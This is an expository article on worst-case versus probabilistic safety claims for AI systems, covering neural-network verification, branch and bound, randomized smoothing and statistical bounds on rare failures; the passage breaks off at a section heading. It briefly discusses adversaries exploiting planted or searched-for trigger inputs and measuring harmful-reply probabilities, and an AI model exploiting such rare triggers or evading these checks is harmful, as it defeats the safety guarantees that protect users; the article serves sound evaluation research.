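# Worst-case and probabilistic safety claims about AI systems, and how rare failures are estimated

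## Two kinds of safety claim and how they are related

A safety claim about an AI system is a statement that some bad outcome will not happen, or will happen only rarely, when people use the system. Engineers make such claims about collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, image classifiers and chatbots. The claims come in two forms. A worst-case claim is that no input in a stated set leads to the bad outcome. A distributional claim is that, when inputs arrive at random, the bad outcome has at most a stated small probability. A system can satisfy the distributional claim but violate the worst-case claim, because it may fail on so few inputs that no random test of practical size would hit one, yet fail every time for a person who knows which input to type.

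*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to how neural networks cope with slightly altered inputs, distinguishes between asking whether any alteration within a given size makes the network err and asking how likely a random alteration is to make it err. According to the guide, most research has addressed the first question. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas point out in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) that a yes or no answer to that question doesn't show what share of the inputs fails.

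### The model, the inputs and the judge

Both claims need the same ingredients. A model M turns an input x into an output M(x); for a chatbot, x is the prompt and M(x) the reply. X is the set of inputs under consideration. The bad event, B, is the outcome that the claim rules out, and a judge decides whether a given output counts as B. The judge may be a keyword filter, a second language model or a person, so long as it returns a yes or a no for each output. The worst-case claim is then

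for every x in X, B does not occur,

and the distributional claim is

Pr(B) ≤ ε when x comes from P,

where P is a probability distribution over inputs and ε, the failure probability, is the upper limit that the claim puts on the chance of B. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the same probability as Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with C for the judge's verdict. They ask for a formal definition of both C and the input distribution, so that there is a definite number to estimate.

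### Randomness in the input and randomness in the output

A chatbot's reply to a fixed prompt is usually random too. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same reply each time. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature can first sharpen or flatten the probabilities; a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged.

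The per-query failure probability, f(x), is the chance that input x produces the bad event when the model samples its output. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability. They found that it is nonzero but below 1% for many prompts, including some that the model refuses on most attempts.

Keeping the two sources of randomness apart gives four possible claims.

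| | No possible output is bad | A sampled output is bad with probability at most ε |
|---|---|---|
| **Every input in X** | f(x) = 0 for all x in X (worst-case claim) | f(x) ≤ ε for all x in X (mixed claim) |
| **An input from P** | f(x) > 0 for at most a share ε of inputs | f(x) averages at most ε over P (distributional claim) |

Under greedy decoding, f(x) is either 0 or 1, so the two columns are the same for any ε below 1. Wu and Hilton use greedy decoding, so only the inputs are random in their experiments.

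When outputs are also random, the columns can differ greatly. Suppose one chatbot always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while another fails on every prompt with a probability of one in a million. Both have a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ on prompts from P, but only the second satisfies the mixed claim. An attacker who finds the first chatbot's bad prompt can make it fail every time, whereas an attacker targeting the second needs about a million attempts, whichever prompts they use.

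The average limits how many inputs can have a high failure probability. By Markov's inequality, if f(x) averages at most ε, then it can exceed a level t on at most a fraction ε/t of inputs. With ε = 10⁻⁶, at most one prompt in 10,000 can fail more than 1% of the time. Jones and colleagues call the fraction of prompts above such a level the behavior frequency, and they forecast it separately from the probability of seeing at least one failure.

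The mixed claim is less familiar than the other two, but it suits language models well, and researchers have begun to prove versions of it. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider a chatbot that should keep to its subject, such as health advice, whatever a user types. For a given forbidden reply, they prove an upper limit on its probability that holds for all prompts, including adversarial ones. Adding these limits over all forbidden replies would bound f(x), but there are far too many replies to add up, so Emde and colleagues only limit the probability of the most likely one. This is weaker than the mixed claim in the table, because many replies that are each improbable can together have a substantial probability.

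Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, present an algorithm that queries several models and tends to release only replies to which enough of them give similar probability. Otherwise it may abstain. For every prompt and any definition of unsafe output, the combined system's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where the operator chooses R and s. If those models have an average risk of 10⁻⁸ on some prompt and R is 100, the combined risk on that prompt is at most 10⁻⁶. This bound is relative to the models' own risk, and on a prompt where all the models fail, the combination fails too. Getting a fixed ε for all prompts therefore requires already knowing that s of the models are safe on every prompt.

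### Why "never" is false for sampled text

Developers might hope for more than the mixed claim, namely that a model never outputs a certain text. For a language model that samples at temperature 1 from its whole vocabulary, this is false whatever the text and whatever the prompt. The model gives each token i a score sᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

Pr(next token is i) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_V)],

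where V is the size of the vocabulary. An exponential is always positive, so every token has a positive probability at every step. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and a product of positive numbers is positive. (A computer may round the very smallest values to zero; the mathematics does not.) Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, rely on this property of softmax to prove that text from a transformer, the standard type of language model, ends sooner or later with probability 1. They add that the proof does not carry over to models with sparse distributions, which can give a token a probability of exactly zero.

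Training also encourages a model to give every word at least a little probability. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) explain why in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*. For each word that occurs in the training text, the model incurs a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave that word. This loss grows without limit as p approaches zero.

A positive probability can still be negligible. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, study when language models reproduce passages of their training data. They calculate that if a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹ per attempt, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. They conclude that the right question is how many tries a model needs to produce a given string,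 not whether it can. For safety claims, the same reasoning favours the mixed claim, with an explicit ε, over a claim of "never" that is false only because the probability is slightly above zero.

Developers can make "never" true for a particular prompt by truncating the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Both set the probability of all other tokens to exactly zero. But the tokens they keep depend on the preceding text, including the prompt. A user can also paste in a passage and ask the model to repeat it. When Cooper and colleagues did this with 3,000 training passages and 3,000 comparable passages from outside the training data, the model OLMo 2 32B Instruct repeated both kinds equally often. A worst-case claim that a capable model never produces a given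 text is therefore unlikely to hold unless X leaves out prompts that already contain the text, or a filter checks the output.

The decoding settings are thus part of the definition of M, and a claim established for one setting need not hold for another. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) examines unlearning, the practice of retraining a model so that it forgets particular facts. Researchers usually test unlearned models with greedy decoding, but Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled replies to questions from TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. After unlearning with a method called LoUK, a single reply at temperature 1 without truncation revealed the forgotten answer 4.9% of the time on average, and at least one of 128 replies did so for 60.2% of questions. With top-p at 0.2, the rate for the models they tested stayed nearly flat as they drew more replies, even at temperature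 1.

These percentages overstate how much the model remembered. A comparison model that had never seen the facts scored 16.9% with one reply and 62.2% with 128, so much of what the judge counted as leakage must have been lucky guesses or the judge's own errors. The evidence that leakage depends on decoding settings is stronger than the evidence for how much leakage there was.

### What follows from what

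A worst-case claim on X implies the distributional claim for every distribution on X, with ε = 0, because if no input fails, it doesn't matter how often each one occurs. The mixed claim also implies the distributional claim for every distribution on X, with the same ε, since an average of numbers that are all at most ε is at most ε. These distributions include the one an attacker would choose, which puts all its weight on the worst input. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) builds this relation into its definitions by requiring the distribution of random alterations to have its support (the set of inputs with positive probability) inside the set that the worst-case definition covers.

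Often P extends beyond any set for which a proof is feasible. Fazlyab and colleagues use a short lemma for this case. If an input from P falls in a region with probability at least p, and no input in the region fails, then the failure probability under P is at most 1 − p. Suppose two input values carry Gaussian noise. An ellipse around their mean with a squared radius of about 6, in units set by the covariance, holds 95% of the probability, so a proof for that ellipse bounds the failure probability at ε = 5%. An engineer who knows the mean and covariance but not the shape of the noise needs a squared radius of 40 for the same 95%. The worst-case proof itself involves no probabilities, but knowing less about P makes it harder, here because it must cover nearly seven times the area.

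Deriving a worst-case claim from a distributional one is much harder. Under greedy decoding, a single bad input x adds its own probability P(x) to the total failure probability, so a claim with limit ε rules out only bad inputs whose probability exceeds ε. To rule out all of them, ε has to be smaller than the probability of the least likely input in X. With sampled outputs, the claim limits the failure probability on x to f(x) ≤ ε/P(x). If ε = 10⁻⁶, a prompt that makes up a thousandth of all traffic can have a failure rate of at most one in a thousand. For a prompt rarer than one in a million, the inequality gives no information.

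An artificial example shows how far apart the two claims can be. Let the inputs be strings of 20 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f), with every string equally likely. There are 16²⁰ = 2⁸⁰ such strings, about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Suppose that a model with greedy decoding behaves well on all of them except one. A random string triggers the failure with probability 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵, so the distributional claim holds with ε = 10⁻²⁴. The chance that a billion random uses include the bad string is below one in a quadrillion, and trying every string at a billion per second would take about 38 million years. The worst-case claim is still false, and someone who knows the string can cause the failure on every attempt.

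Random hexadecimal strings, like those in the example, are one of the eight input distributions in Wu and Hilton's experiments. They study rare failures because rare inputs can become much more likely when the distribution changes, especially when an adversary changes it. A person can know the bad string because they planted it or because they searched for it with access to the model's internals, and its rarity under P offers no protection in either case.

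### From one use to many

A small ε can still mean a likely failure once a system is in wide use. If each use fails independently with probability ε, then all n uses go well with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and n = 10⁶, the probability of at least one failure is about 63%. It is about 10% for a hundred thousand uses and 95% for three million. As a rule of thumb, the first failure becomes likely when n approaches 1/ε.

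Emde and colleagues work back from the number of forbidden replies an owner can tolerate to the ε the owner needs. A chatbot that handles 10 requests a second receives about 3 × 10⁸ a year, so an owner who can tolerate one forbidden reply a year needs an ε of roughly 10⁻⁹. This is correct if ε limits the total probability of a forbidden reply, but their certificate limits the probability of each forbidden reply separately. If the list held 1,000 forbidden replies, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the owner could expect about 300 a year.

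The formula also assumes that every use carries the same risk. Jones and colleagues use a more general version, 1 − (1 − f(x₁))(1 − f(x₂))…(1 − f(xₙ)), which gives each prompt its own failure probability, so a few risky prompts can account for most of the total risk. The difference is large in the unlearning results, where users resend the same question. If every TOFU question had carried the average risk of 4.9%, 128 replies would have exposed the answer 99.8% of the time. The measured figure was 60.2%, because some questions leaked readily and others hardly at all. A cruder bound holds even when uses are not independent. If each use fails with probability at most ε, the chance of any failure in n uses is at most nε.

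### What each claim takes for granted

A worst-case claim is only as useful as the set of inputs it covers. Proofs for aircraft collision-avoidance networks cover stated ranges of sensor readings, and proofs for image classifiers typically cover small changes to pixel values. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organized, notes that in practice camera images change because of rain, fog or people tampering with the scene, and these changes need not resemble small pixel changes. The workshop's participants also worried that too large a set can make a system overcautious and therefore less safe.

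A distributional claim depends on the distribution P. The workshop report warns that probabilistic guarantees may miss rare events and are brittle when the distribution shifts. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that prompts in testing and in use come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that real deployments may break this assumption.

Both kinds of claim depend on the judge that decides which replies count as failures, and a proof has no advantage over a statistical test in this respect. Emde and colleagues cannot list every off-topic reply, so they use a finite collection of examples, and their certificate covers only that collection. Jones and colleagues needed to measure whether a reply gave useful instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They used three proxies: the probability of one particular harmful sentence, the probability of a telltale keyword within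 that sentence, and the presence of the keyword anywhere in a sampled reply. By the third measure, a safety warning containing the keyword would count as a failure. In the unlearning experiments, measures of word overlap gave high scores to answers that got the sensitive fact wrong, because the rest of the sentence matched.

Kalai and colleagues do not need to choose a judge because their bound holds for every set of unsafe outputs at once. They must still assume that harm is a property of a single output, so the bound does not cover harms that arise from several interactions. Repeated calls can leak information bit by bit even when each reply stays within its limit.

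## Proving a property for every input

Testing a network on one input doesn't guarantee how it will behave on any other. A proof of a worst-case claim has to cover every input in a region X, which contains infinitely many points when the inputs are sensor readings or pixel values. Verification programs do this by passing ranges of values through the network instead of single values. If the resulting range of outputs contains no bad output, then no input in X leads to the bad event.

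### Passing bounds through the layers

A standard neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The most common is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, starts from a lower and an upper limit for each input. To find the largest value that a neuron's weighted sum can take, the program uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. The opposite choice gives the smallest value. ReLU then turns any negative limit into zero, and the program repeats the calculation for the next layer.

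Take a network with one input x, two neurons and one output:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = a − b.

Let X be the range from −1 to 1, and let the bad event be y > 0.6. The worst-case claim is true, because y is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and stays there. Interval propagation can't prove it. The first neuron, a, lies between 0 and 1 and the second, b, between 0 and 0.5, so the method concludes only that y ≤ 1. But y could equal 1 only if a = 1, which requires x = 1, and b = 0, which requires x ≤ 0.5. No input meets both conditions, but the method doesn't track that a and b depend on the same x.

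The precision lost by using intervals compounds with network depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, compared tighter linear bounds with a version that used intervals for some inner neurons. In digit-recognition networks with 256 neurons per layer, switching to intervals moved the output bounds by about 4 to 6 with four layers and by 750 or more with six.

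Linear bounds keep track of the shared input. The method CROWN encloses each neuron between two straight lines. If a neuron's sum z can lie anywhere between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at least λ(x − 0.5), which gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − λ(x − 0.5).

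With λ = 0, the right-hand side still reaches 1. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slope, which here is 0.5. The two x terms then cancel and leave y ≤ 0.75, which is tighter but still doesn't prove that y ≤ 0.6.

### Splitting the region

When a bound is too loose, the program can cut the region in two and try again on each part. A good place to cut is x = 0.5, where the second neuron switches on. The table gives the upper bounds on y before and after the cut.

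| Region | Interval bound | Best linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

To the left of the cut, b is 0 and a is at most 0.5. To the right, both neurons are on, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. One split and linear bounds therefore prove the claim. Interval bounds alone would also prove it, but only after the right-hand part is cut into five pieces of width 0.1.

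*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes this procedure, called branch and bound, as a loop over a list of unresolved regions. The program takes a region from the list and computes bounds for it. If the bounds show that the whole region is safe, the program discards it. If they show that the whole region is unsafe, any point in it is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise, the program splits the region and puts the parts back on the list. It can split the range of an input or, as the strongest programs often do, split on whether a particular ReLU is on or off. With 30 undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2³⁰ on/off combinations, or about a billion.

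A verification method is sound if every proof and counterexample it produces is correct. It is complete if it always produces one or the other in finite time. Interval propagation and CROWN are sound but incomplete, since they can end with "unknown", as they did in the example. Branch and bound can make them complete, although a program that hits its time limit also ends with "unknown". *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best programs for large networks usually give up completeness.

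Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exactly verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. All known complete methods can therefore take time exponential in the network's size, though many practical cases are much easier.

### What verification programs can prove

Verification tools compete each year to prove or refute claims about neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 3,373 claims in the main track, each with its own network, input region and time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU). It solved 3,164 claims (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its two developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second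 with 3,108.

The table shows the winner's results on six of the 24 groups of claims.

| Group | Parameters per network | Claims | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
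| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

ACAS Xu, a standard test case for verification, consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft. When researchers first verified these networks, checking a claim took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 claims with a limit of 116 seconds per claim.

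For image classifiers, the usual claim is local robustness, which means that the network assigns the same class to every image in which no pixel value differs by more than ε from a given image (here ε is a distance, not a failure probability). Other claims in the competition are that a controller remains stable, that predicted power flows stay within a grid's limits, and that a network's output rises when its input does.

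The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove claims about it. The winner proved every claim about VGG-16, the largest network, but left more than a third of the claims about the tiny transformers unsolved. Some of the VGG-16 claims covered changes to only a single pixel. Transformers also contain more kinds of nonlinear function than ReLU networks, and each kind needs its own bounds.

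The participants choose the claims, so the 94% doesn't measure what share of useful safety claims these programs can settle. Nearly a third of the claims come from safeNLP, and without them the winner's share falls to 91%. On a new group that deliberately includes hard cases, the winner solved 38 of 60. The networks in that group were specially trained to make proofs easier, which lowers accuracy. One of them classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and a program could prove it both correct and robust for 66.0% when each pixel value could change by up to 2/255 of its full range. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255, these figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

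A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. The organizers penalized 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner, for being wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. On the small transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims, while the winner reported 123. This is weak evidence that ACT is better, because the group's designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. ACT also received ten penalties on other groups. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that rounding can decide whether an input very close to the limit counts as a counterexample.

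### From nearby images to all prompts

Language models are much larger than the networks in the competition. OLMo 2 32B, the model in the passage-copying experiment described earlier, has over 200 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and about 400,000 times as many as the small transformers. Standard programs need to fit both the network's weights and the matrices for the linear bounds in one GPU's memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights across two GPUs and obtained identical bounds with 34–39% lower peak memory use. In branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes for individual neurons used more memory than the weights.

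Results for actual language models are so far much weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same next token when the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model change slightly. The method certified 40% of 50 samples for changes of up to 0.002. It relies on a safety factor of 2, which has experimental support but no proof. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54%. *BlockCert* (2025) covers TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, but offers no formal guarantee for all possible inputs.

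Even with unlimited computing power, proving a property for every input requires a precise statement of which inputs are covered and what counts as a correct output. For images within a small distance of a given image, two numbers per pixel define the set, and the correct label is known because a change too small to see doesn't turn a stop sign into something else. The set of all prompts has no single correct output, and it can't be described by ranges of values because tokens are discrete. The number of prompts also grows exponentially with length. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 4 × 10³⁷ prompts of just eight tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A proof for every prompt in a set is feasible only if the set has a compact description that the verifier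 can exploit.

The right answer can also differ between prompts that are only a small distance apart, since adding the word "not" can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. And the judge has to assess a whole reply instead of comparing a single label with the correct one.

For the safeNLP claims, the designers turned sentences into regions that existing programs can handle. They started with sentences such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. They generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to convert them into vectors of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained all the vectors. The verifier then had to prove that a small classifier with 4,000 parameters gives the same answer throughout the box. It found counterexamples in 61% of the boxes, but a point in a box need not correspond to any real sentence. A rewording that the designers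 didn't generate may also lie outside the box. The proof covers only the classifier, not the language model that produces the vectors.

This difficulty helps explain why Emde and colleagues and Kalai and colleagues obtained the guarantees for all prompts described earlier by changing how the system produces or releases its replies, rather than by analyzing the model's layers. The changes make a limit hold by construction.

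### Bounding a failure probability region by region

Branch and bound can also establish a distributional claim, with no sampling error. The program sorts regions into safe, bad and undecided, and adds up the probability that P gives to each kind. The failure probability then satisfies

P(bad regions) ≤ Pr(B) ≤ 1 − P(safe regions).

In the two-neuron example, suppose the bad event is now y > 0.4 and x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The region from −1 to 0 is safe and has a probability of 50%, while the region from 0.5 to 1 is bad and has a probability of 25%. The region between them is undecided, so the failure probability lies between 25% and 50%. Halving the undecided part three times narrows this to between 28.1% and 31.3%. The true value is 30%, because y exceeds 0.4 exactly when x does.

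An early method, *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018), used linear bounds over a single region of inputs. It considered an image with random noise and the margin by which the correct class outscores another class. CROWN, a worst-case method, supplies a linear function that is never above this margin. The distribution of a linear function of the noise is easy to calculate or bound, so the chance that the function is positive gives a lower limit on the chance that the correct class stays ahead. By allowing a failure probability of 0.01%, *PROVEN* could certify noise levels up to 78.9% higher than the worst-case method could for small networks, and up to 32.8% higher for large ones. The levels are higher because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, whereas in the worst case every pixel changes in the most harmful direction.

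Using more regions tightens the limits, as far as time allows. Boetius and colleagues proved that their version is sound and, under mild conditions, complete. In a robustness study of ACAS Xu, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier program. But in general, the problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which researchers believe is harder than finding one.

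In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose the cuts more carefully. Their program samples inputs, keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and uses them to divide the region into boxes along this boundary. CROWN checks each box, and the program then divides the undecided box with the highest probability. The samples only guide the cuts, so an unlucky sample makes the result less precise but not wrong.

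They tested nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs and counted any "clear of conflict" output as a failure. The table compares three of the results with those of ProbStar, an earlier method.

| Network | Failure probability (Li and colleagues) | Time | Failure probability (ProbStar) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0–1.5% | 47 s | 0.3–6.6% | 316 s |
| 3-1 | 2.8–7.7% | 190 s | 3.1–8.6% | 274 s |
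| 3-7 | 0.01–7.6% | 386 s | 0.2–8.8% | 465 s |

Since both methods are sound, the true value must lie in both ranges. For network 1-6, that puts it between 0.3% and 1.5%, a narrower range than either method gives alone. A basic branch-and-bound program that always halves a region along its longest side failed to finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. Boetius and colleagues report 21 seconds for a different task, so the two results don't conflict.

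These ranges are certain but wide. Across the nine networks, the undecided regions held between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability. The program kept dividing until no undecided box held more than 0.001%, but more than a thousand of these boxes remained along the limit. A few thousand random tests would usually give a narrower range, but it would hold only with a stated confidence. To establish a failure probability of one in a million, the program would have to shrink the undecided part by a factor of more than 10,000.

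More inputs make this harder. Dividing each input into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes for five inputs and a billion for nine, and an image or a prompt has thousands of inputs. Li and colleagues obtained ranges 8 to 65 percentage points wide for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and only 100 hidden neurons.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the same accounting to a language model's possible replies to one prompt. The replies form a tree that branches at every token, and the model gives the probability of each branch. Once a partial reply counts as harmful, so does every continuation, and the program adds the probability of that branch to a lower limit on f(x), the per-query failure probability. One prompt asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, and replies were classified as harmful using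 a keyword list. At temperature 1 with top-k set to 10, the program proved that f(x) is at least 4 × 10⁻⁷ after generating about 1,000 tokens. Random sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful reply.

The lower limit rules out any smaller value of f(x) for that prompt, but a safety claim needs an upper limit. A reply that begins harmlessly can still turn harmful, so the program can't count a branch as safe until the reply ends. Nazeri and colleagues had to use random sampling instead, which gave an upper limit of 5.2% with 95% confidence, more than 100,000 times the lower limit.

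### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing derives a worst-case claim from a probability. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard version, which turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the input, runs the base classifier on the result, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent class.

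Suppose that the base classifier gives class A with probability p when its input is x plus noise, and that p is above one half. Then the smoothed classifier returns A for every input whose distance from x is less than

r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.25, the radius r is 0.32 for p = 0.9 and 0.58 for p = 0.99.

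The formula works because moving the input by a small distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs by d, and the old and new clouds largely overlap, which limits how far the probability of class A can fall. It falls most when the base classifier outputs A only on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In that case, the probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The argument doesn't depend on the base classifier's layers or size, so the method works for networks far too large for branch and bound.

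Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, using a standard confidence bound for proportions. The worst-case claim then holds with 99.9% confidence instead of certainty. The number of samples also caps the radius at 3.8σ, because the lower limit on p is 0.99993 even if all 100,000 answers agree.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using an image-generating model to remove most of the noise before classification. If each value in an image runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 allows a single value to change by half its range, but if all 150,528 values change equally, each can change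 by only about a third of one brightness step out of 255.

The guarantee does not cover the base classifier without noise, which may misclassify x itself. To rely on the guarantee, an operator has to deploy the smoothed classifier and run the base classifier many times for each input. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it makes the images harder to recognize, which lowers both p and accuracy.

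Normally distributed noise can't be added to words, so for text classifiers, *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) randomly replaces words with synonyms instead. The resulting guarantee covers every version of a sentence that an attacker can make by swapping words for listed synonyms, but not sentences changed in other ways.

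## Certifying a failure rate by random sampling

Proofs that cover every input are still infeasible for most large models, but random testing works on a model of any size because the tester only has to run it. The tester draws inputs independently from the tested distribution P, collects one output for each, and counts the outputs that the judge classes as bad. The true failure rate, p, is the probability that one such test fails. p is unknown, but the number of failures limits how large it can plausibly be.

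### When no test fails

If each test fails with probability p, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For any p above ε, this is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the tester chooses n large enough that

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ.

A system with a failure rate above ε would then get through all n tests with probability less than δ. If no test fails, the tester can state with confidence 1 − δ that p ≤ ε. Solving for n gives

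n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε.

| Limit on the failure rate (ε) | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Since ln 20 is about 3, n tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 300 tests without a failure support a limit of 1%. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 1.5 times as many tests, but lowering the limit by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

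To certify under this rule that a system will fail at most once, on average, in its next N uses, a developer must show that its failure rate is at most 1/N, which takes 3N tests without a failure. Certifying that the chance of any failure in those N uses is at most 5% takes about 60N such tests.

A system must also fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. When the limit is one failure in 1,000 uses and passing requires 2,995 tests without a failure, a system that fails once in 2,000 uses, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 74% chance.

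### When some tests fail

The Clopper–Pearson interval (1934) extends this reasoning to any number of failures k. Its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ/2, and its lower limit is the value at which k or more would have probability δ/2. A tester who needs only an upper limit can use δ in place of δ/2, which for k = 0 gives the zero-failure bound. With no failures in 50 tests, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 5.8% on its own and 7.1% as part of a two-sided interval.

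Each failure increases the number of tests needed to certify the same limit. Supporting a limit of one in 1,000 takes about 4,740 tests with one failure, 6,300 with two and 17,000 with ten. The tester has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. Suppose someone plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and extends the test to 4,740, hoping to see no more. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

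Hoeffding's inequality is a popular alternative, but it requires far more tests than necessary when the failure rate is small. It states that the true rate exceeds the observed rate by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). If no test fails, certifying p ≤ ε this way takes ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) tests. With δ = 0.05, that is 1.5 million tests for ε = 10⁻³ and 1.5 trillion for ε = 10⁻⁶. The number grows as 1/ε² because the inequality allows for as much variation as a test that fails half the time would produce, whereas the results of a test that almost never fails vary far less.

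*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents software for testing neural networks with random inputs. In one example, the goal is 99.9% confidence that a small network's output stays inside a given circle with a probability of at least 99.9%. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that covers the whole distribution of a quantity, required 3,800,452 samples. A method that uses only the most extreme sample required 12,510, and the zero-failure formula gives 6,905. The largest sample provides more information, since it estimates the probability that the output falls within any given distance of the center, to within 0.001.

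### What the confidence refers to

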